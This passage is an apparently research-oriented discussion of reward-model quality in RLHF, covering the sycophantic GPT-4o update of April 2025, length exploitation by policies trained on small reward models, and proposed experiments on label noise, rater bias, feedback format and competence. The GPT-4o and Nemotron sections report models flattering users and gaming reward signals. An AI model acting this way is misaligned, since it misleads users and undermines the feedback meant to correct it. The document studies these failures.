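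How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy results also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark of personal preferences predicts policy results much better than other benchmarks. Researchers who present a new benchmark usually choose the policy tests too, so a fair comparison would need tests chosen by someone else.

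In the robot tasks, a closer correlation with the gold reward didn't reliably lead to better policies. Together with the results above, this limits what we can learn about feedback from a reward model's accuracy, since two kinds of feedback may produce equally accurate reward models but very different policies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

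The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

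A small shift in how rewards are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 0.3 and raises its thumbs-up reward by 0.5. If the main reward has a weight of 70% and the thumbs-up reward 30%, flattery changes the total by −0.06. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it changes the total by +0.02. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

#### Why the tests missed it

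OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't asked specifically about sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and product usage. If users' approval was biased towards agreeable answers, that bias affected both the tests and the training signal, just as held-out judgments from biased raters share the bias of the training data.

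Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try new versions early.

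In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

#### Several possible causes

The episode shows that a preference for agreeable answers can pass through a major developer's training and testing and reach a very large number of people, but it doesn't show which property of the feedback was responsible. One possible cause is limited expressiveness, since a thumbs-up can't express "pleasant to read but bad advice". Another is poor calibration to the task, since users may not know at the time that the advice is bad. Users may also know and prefer flattery anyway, or the people who press the buttons may differ from those who don't. Random misclicks are an unlikely explanation, since they wouldn't favour agreeable answers.

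Even the role of the thumbs-up signal is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each of the changes may have contributed. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse. The published accounts don't report a version trained without the new signal but otherwise identical.

Other developers have disclosed problems with length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes policies that earned higher rewards from a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on a test of difficult user requests, even after scores were adjusted for style. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't always produce policies that did better on that test.

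The comparison suggests that the extra length may come from the size of the reward model rather than from the raters. A small model may rely on length as a shortcut even when the judgments it learned from favoured longer answers only because they were better. In the similar case of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, the extra length came from the AI judges' criteria.

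## Experiments that would separate the effects

OpenAI couldn't say which part of its feedback made GPT-4o sycophantic, because it had changed several things at once. Most studies of human feedback have the same problem on a smaller scale. To separate the causes, researchers need experiments that change one property at a time, on material where they know the right answers.

Four hypotheses about what mainly limits reward models lead to different predictions. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the known answers, not with held-out judgments.

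| Main limit | With more labels | With more raters per item | With harder items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Accuracy keeps rising towards the level reached with clean labels | Labels improve at every difficulty | Accuracy falls, but more labels make up for it |
| Shared bias | Accuracy stalls below that level | No gain, and sometimes a loss | The loss depends on how much the answers differ in the overrated quality, such as length |
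| Answer format | The order of the answers improves, but the gaps between scores can stay wrong | A small gain, since split votes hint at how strong a preference is | Richer answers help wherever raters can judge the material |
| Raters' competence | Accuracy stalls on hard items only | A gain on easy items and a loss on the hardest | Accuracy falls steeply, and good reference answers restore it |

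Shared bias and lack of competence are the hardest to tell apart, because raters who can't check an answer tend to rely on the same cues, such as length. Showing them a correct answer helps to separate the two. If raters then stop favouring long answers, they had been using length as a substitute for knowledge; otherwise, the bias has another source.

### Replacing human errors with random ones

Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of programs and, in 2,000 of them, pick the program that does worse on tests they never see. Researchers then train a reward model on each of three sets of labels: the correct labels, the raters' labels, and the correct labels with 2,000 flipped at random. The last two sets cover the same pairs and contain the same number of errors, so any difference between the reward models trained on them must come from which pairs the raters got wrong.

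The difference could be large. In the earlier example of raters who are mostly wrong on a fifth of the items, a reward model that can tell those items from the rest will approach 80% accuracy. If the same number of errors is spread at random, the model will approach 100%.

A fourth version of the data could have labels flipped at random within bands of difficulty, so that hard pairs keep their high error rate. If this version did as much harm as the raters' labels, the difficulty of the mislabeled pairs would be enough to explain the harm. If it did less, something more specific about the raters' mistakes would also matter, such as a preference for tidy code.

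Researchers have made similar comparisons with classifiers, and the results conflict. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) cites findings that image models do substantially worse with human errors than with random ones. In *AlleNoise* (2024), a text classification benchmark with 15% errors, real errors led to lower test accuracy than any artificial kind tested. The model fitted the real errors almost as easily as clean labels, which suggests it learned them as if they were correct. But *NoisywikiHow* (2023), also a text benchmark, found that models generalize much better with real errors than with random ones at the same rate. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) likewise found real errors less harmful.

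Differences in the kind of mistake may explain part of this conflict. In the 2019 image study, the wrong labels came from web searches. A search for "Mouser", meant to find cats, returned mostly toy guns and the listings of an electronics distributor. A toy gun labeled "cat" does little to stop a model from telling cats and dogs apart. A wrong comparison always ranks the worse of two answers to the same question higher, so human errors in preference data are probably more harmful than these image labels.

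Researchers could also vary the amount of human error by correcting a random quarter, half or three quarters of the raters' mistakes. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced this kind of control for images, with a benchmark that contains real labeling errors from the web at chosen rates.

### Labeling the same items twice

To separate slips from lasting differences, a group of raters can judge the same pairs twice, a week or more apart, with the order of the two answers reversed the second time. If the better answer in each pair is known, three figures are enough to divide the errors into slips, personal errors and shared errors. These are how often raters repeat their own verdict, how often they agree with each other and how often they are right, for example 82%, 70% and 74% (invented numbers).

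1. By the earlier formula for repeated judgments, consistency of 82% implies a slip rate of 10%.
2. By the earlier calculation for raters with lasting differences, agreement of 70% then means that two raters share a settled view on 81% of pairs.
3. Without slips, raters would be right 80% of the time instead of 74%. If their settled errors were independent, two raters would share a view on only 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). If they all erred on the same pairs, they would share a view on every pair. The 81% is about 40% of the way from 68% to 100%, so a good part of the settled error is shared.

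The calculation assumes the same slip rate on every pair, so it works best on pairs of similar difficulty. The first two steps still work on matters of taste, but the third doesn't, because it needs a right answer.

The researchers can then test how each part affects a reward model. One training set contains two judgments of each pair by the same rater, and another contains one judgment from each of two raters. If only slips matter, the two sets should be equally useful. If the set with two raters does better, the lasting differences between raters matter too.

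*PrefMoE* (2026) shows that disagreement between raters can be harmful in itself. It increased the number of raters for simulated robot tasks while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed, and several existing methods performed worse. One was designed to filter out individual wrong labels, which gave it little protection against raters who wanted different things.

Repeated labels are useful for measurement, but using the whole training budget on them is a poor choice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted the labels that a panel of raters would give, and in all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer. A sensible compromise is to label a few hundred pairs repeatedly and the rest once.

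### Different formats for equal paid time

In this experiment, the same raters spend equal paid time on each format. Half start with plain comparisons and half with graded ones, so that fatigue doesn't affect only one format. Every item appears in both formats, but no rater sees the same item twice.

The reward models from the two sessions show which format is the better purchase. To find out why, the researchers can reduce the data in steps. The accuracies below are invented:

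| Training data | Accuracy | Change from the row above | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain comparisons from the session | 72.0% | – | – |
| Plain comparisons, cut to the number of graded ones | 71.2% | −0.8 | Grading is slower |
| Graded comparisons, reduced to the winner | 70.6% | −0.6 | Grading distracts raters from picking the winner |
| Graded comparisons in full | 73.1% | +2.5 | The grades contain extra information |

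In this example, grading adds a net 1.1 points, after slower and less accurate judgments offset more than half the benefit of the extra information.

Earlier studies that compared feedback formats usually had to change the loss function too. The threshold method of Afsharrad and colleagues avoids this for graded comparisons. With a single threshold at zero, it becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so one family of losses can handle both graded and binary comparisons.

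The human side of this experiment could follow *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 917 online raters to five screen layouts for marking hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Three raters judged each of 3,000 tweets in every layout. The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each layout, repeating the training ten times with different random seeds.

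The layout of the questions also affected the labels. Raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech and offensive language questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they answered the hate speech question for all their tweets first. On a test set that combined all the layouts, the models' average accuracy for offensive language ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. The correct labels for these tweets are unknown, so the study can't show which layout produced better labels.

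Kern and colleagues gave each rater only one layout. This prevents one format from influencing a rater's judgments in the next, as may have happened when the HelpSteer2 raters graded answers before comparing them. But it requires more raters, because chance differences between the groups add to the uncertainty.

Time per answer can measure cost, but it is a poor substitute for asking raters how sure they are. *ResponseRank* (2025) found a median within-rater correlation of only −0.08 between response time and strength of preference.

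### Changing what raters know

To test the effect of competence, the researchers vary whether the raters are specialists, whether they have three minutes or thirty, and whether they are given reference answers. The tasks have answers that the researchers can check but the raters can't see, such as programs with hidden tests or questions about a long passage. A separate group of raters judges the items beforehand to measure their difficulty.

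Some outputs should come from a policy trained to win raters' approval, since such policies learn to hide their faults. About a tenth of the reference answers should be wrong, to show whether raters use a reference to check an output or just copy the reference's conclusion. The researchers would record raters' accuracy, their confidence, how often they make the same errors as each other, and the accuracy of the resulting reward models at each level of difficulty.

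*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a partial version of this experiment. The same raters labeled three similar sets of comparisons, with more help for each successive set. The researchers measured how much each set improved an existing reward model whose average benchmark score was 71.0.

| What raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines | 1.1 |
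| The full protocol, including search engines and leading language models | 3.2 |

The researchers first trained reward models on each of the three sets and found that the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The difference of 0.7 between the first two rows could therefore come from differences in the material, but the much larger gain in the last row probably does not. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from better human judgment and how much from raters passing on a language model's output.

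Rater competence may matter more as reward models improve. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human judgments can improve them further.

#### Training and checking the raters

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, suggest having raters judge summaries on four criteria (accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency), using a six-point scale with no middle option because people overuse the middle. Raters would first complete at least ten practice items adequately, with their ratings allowed to differ from the experts' by one point. Researchers would occasionally include expert-rated items as checks and discard the data of raters whose ratings differed too much from the experts'.

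Under the same advice, experts first rate items until they agree well enough with one another. A small group of raters then tries to match their ratings, and the researchers recruit everyone else only after that.

These steps should reduce careless mistakes, but in an experiment they can alter the property under study. Practice with expert feedback teaches raters the experts' tastes, which raises agreement and may spread the experts' biases. Excluding raters who differ from the experts removes honest disagreement as well as careless mistakes. Hagendorff and Fabi are themselves wary of agreement reached through discussion. In one study of summaries, researchers agreed in 73% of cases at first and 95% after talking, and the increase may partly reflect a wish to conform. Experimenters should therefore train raters the same way in every condition and keep the excluded judgments for a separate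 analysis.

### Varying all four properties together

To show whether one flaw makes another worse, an experiment has to vary the properties together. With two levels for each of the four properties, this means training a reward model on each of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

| Property | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | No added flips | A program flips 10% of labels at random |
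| Shared bias | No added bias | A program changes 10% of labels to favour the longer answer |
| Format | Raters pick a winner | Raters also say how much better it is |
| Competence | No reference answer | A reference answer |

The researchers would need human raters only for the four combinations of format and competence, because a program can add the random flips and the length bias afterwards. The raters' own errors remain in the data, so the researchers would use the known answers to count the wrong labels in each cell.

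Every cell helps to estimate every effect. The effect of reference answers, for example, is the average accuracy of the eight cells with them minus the average of the eight without. The cells also reveal interactions, where the effect of one property depends on another. Here is an invented example, averaged over the other two properties:

| | Winner only | Winner and strength |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 70.0% | 70.5% |
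| Reference answer | 73.0% | 76.0% |

Recording strength of preference adds 0.5 points when raters have no reference answer and 3.0 points when they have one. The average gain of 1.75 points overstates the first effect and understates the second. A developer with these results would pay for strength ratings only if raters could check responses against a reference answer.

An interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice that of an average effect, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many training runs. An interaction can also appear because accuracy is measured as a percentage. An improvement that adds three points at 70% accuracy can't add three at 98%, so the researchers should check whether the interaction also appears in log-odds.

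### A common scale for damage

To compare flaws as different as a time limit and a missing grade, the researchers can ask what rate of random flips would do the same damage. They start from correct labels, flip 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of them, and measure the reward model's accuracy each time. These accuracies are invented:

| Planted flips | Accuracy with 10,000 labels | Accuracy with 100,000 labels |
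|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 76.5% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 74.0% | 79.1% |
| 30% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| 40% | 64.0% | 74.4% |

Suppose that, with 10,000 labels, leaving out strength of preference lowers accuracy to 77.1%, a shared preference for long answers to 75.0%, and a three-minute limit to 72.6%. By interpolation, these flaws would lower accuracy as much as flipping 6%, 16% and 24% of the labels, respectively.

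The result depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 labels, random flips do less harm but the length bias remains. If accuracy with the bias is 75.5% at this size, the bias is equivalent to flipping about 37% of labels instead of 16%. A study should therefore report the equivalent flip rate for more than one dataset size.

It should also report separate rates for the reward model's accuracy and the policy's results, because a policy can exploit a bias that barely affects accuracy. The scale is imprecise where the curve is flat. With 10,000 labels, a one-point error in accuracy shifts the equivalent flip rate by about seven points near the top of the table but only 1.5 near the bottom.

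The curves must start from correct labels, so those that Shen and colleagues measured on public datasets can't supply the scale.

### How large the experiments must be

Suppose the researchers want to detect an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 72%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84. If they test the two reward models on separate sets of comparisons, each set needs

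n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.02² ≈ 8,100

comparisons. A standard correction for counting whole answers raises this to about 8,200.

An experiment needs fewer comparisons if it tests both models on the same ones. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, comparisons that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better. In a paired test, the expression in the second pair of brackets becomes the share of comparisons that exactly one model gets right.

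| Share that exactly one model gets right | Test comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 41% (the models' errors are unrelated) | 8,100 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the chance of detecting a difference between models rises as their agreement increases. A generative reward model's judgments may also vary between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging repeated predictions can help detect differences several times smaller, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for repeated answers.

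If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a true difference of two points appears as one point, and researchers need four times as many comparisons to detect it.

When a small test finds no difference between two models, that is weak evidence that there is none. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of 500 paired comparisons, the true difference would have to be 5.6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Many published comparisons have this weakness. *evalci* (2026) notes that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. It reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

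#### Variation between training runs

Training the same reward model twice on the same data can also give different results, because the random seed sets the starting values and the order of the examples. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, however large the test set.

If two models are tested on the same 8,000 comparisons and exactly one of them is right on 20% of these, the researchers would need about eight runs per condition to detect a two-point difference in accuracy. Running each cell of the 16-cell experiment once provides eight runs per condition, because each average covers eight cells. A second run per cell would let the researchers estimate the variation between runs directly.

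The one-point figure is an assumption, but results can vary substantially between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe for a language model with different seeds and found roughly twice as much variation between runs as from the sampling of test questions. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. They agreed less when their underlying language models came from different pretraining runs.

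*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that the pretraining seed explained 74% and 90% of the variation in results after further training in its two main experiments, neither of which involved reward models. Ten runs from a single base model could therefore make a finding look more general than it is, so the experiment should use several base models.

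#### Variation between raters

Raters are another source of uncertainty, because one person's judgments tend to reflect the same habits. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the errors of any one rater have a correlation of 0.05, 9,000 judgments are only as informative as about 2,600 independent ones (9,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05)). The analysis should therefore treat raters, rather than individual judgments, as independent samples. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking raters across items raised the budget needed for significant results. In one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

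In the 16-cell experiment, each average for format or competence uses eight training runs but only two collections of human feedback. Recruiting more raters and having each judge fewer pairs would improve those estimates more than extra training runs would.

#### Controls

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes controls that would work here too. In a null test, the researchers randomly split the data from one condition and check that comparing the halves shows no effect. In a positive control, they add a flaw of known size, such as 20% random flips, and check that the experiment detects it. They also decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as none.

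The 16 cells allow estimates of 15 effects, four of single properties and 11 of combinations. If none of the effects were real, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. The researchers should therefore name the few effects they care about before collecting the data.

### How far existing studies get

Simulations have come closest to varying several properties at once. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* varied the error rate and the kind of feedback together. The two interacted, with comparisons overtaking demonstrations when people made many errors. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* also combined different formats with different noise levels, but its noise had no consistent direction. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) varied a simulated expert's accuracy and the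 kind of help it gave, which was either recommending an action or changing the reward.

With language models, Afsharrad and colleagues varied the kind and amount of error in graded comparisons. The average RewardBench score was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.757 with half the labels replaced at random, and 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them replaced. Shifting grades by one level hardly mattered. Each grade was equally likely to move up or down, so these shifts aren't a bias, although the paper calls them systematic. They can turn a slight preference into a tie, but they can't reverse it.

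These results also show why repeated runs matter. The reasoning score was 0.804 with clean labels, 0.726 with 75% of grades shifted and 0.881 with all of them shifted. More error is unlikely to have improved the model's reasoning, so chance in training probably moved this score by several points.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, crossed the quality of labels with the budget. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and an unreliable one $0.10, and measured which mixture trained the best classifier:

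| Budget | Best share of unreliable labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels worked best when the budget was small but were useless when it was large. An experiment that tests only one budget could therefore favor either cheap or accurate labels, depending on the budget chosen. However, the tasks were questions with definite answers, and the cheap labels came from a small language model, whose mistakes may differ from people's.

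Frankel and colleagues tested random flips and biased teachers on real comparisons, but in separate experiments. The studies with human raters mostly vary one property, such as the layout in Kern and colleagues' experiment or the amount of help in Skywork's. None of these studies independently varies random error, shared bias, format and competence in one experiment with human raters, so it is still unknown how these properties combine in real preference data.

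### Objections to these experiments

#### Tasks with checkable answers are unusual

Developers need reward models most for tasks with no answer key, such as writing condolence letters, and results from programs and factual questions may not apply to those tasks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgment, providing evidence about a question, and having the authority to decide it. Raters who extend the developers' judgment can be wrong about what the developers want, and raters who provide evidence can be wrong about the facts, but if raters have the authority to decide, a sincere minority view isn't an error.

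Some of the results should still carry over to matters of taste, though the effects of expertise are the least likely to. People misclick on matters of taste too, and researchers can measure this by asking the same question again. They can also have raters think about a few pairs for half an hour, then check the same raters' quick judgments against these considered ones. Format may matter more for taste, because survey researchers have found that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts, as Kern and colleagues note.

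#### AI stand-ins may err differently from people

Replacing human raters with programs would make the experiments much cheaper. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), policies trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than policies trained on ratings from eight people. But the people often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar gold rewards, which simulated raters wouldn't do.

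Simulated teachers can also mislead researchers about which method is best. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested methods for choosing the most useful pairs to ask about. Its own method generally matched or beat the alternatives when a simulated teacher gave the labels, but no method beat choosing pairs at random when the labels were crowdsourced.

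A stand-in for human labelers is more trustworthy if it makes the kinds of mistakes humans make. The researchers could train one on the errors from the programming experiment, then check whether its labels harm reward models as much as new human labels do. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* takes a related approach with images, generating label errors that depend on an image's features.

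#### The cost is high

If each of the four human collections contains 5,000 comparisons at ten minutes each, the raters work about 3,300 hours, which costs about $83,000 at an assumed $25 an hour. If the experiment uses specialists instead of reference answers to test competence, the total rises to about $460,000, because half the hours then cost $250 each, the rate that *Multimodal RewardBench* reports. The higher total is close to Lambert's estimate of the cost of one typical data contract.

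The researchers could train reward models for only eight well-chosen cells of the 16. This would save computing but not rater time, because those eight would still include all four combinations of format and competence. It would also make some interactions impossible to tell apart.

Replacing human errors with random label flips is the cheapest experiment and a good one to run first, because it needs only one collection of human labels, at about $21,000. If random flips did as much harm as the raters' mistakes, even as the number of labels grew, developers could treat those mistakes as noise and buy more labels. If the raters' mistakes did more harm, the more expensive experiments would be needed to find out why.
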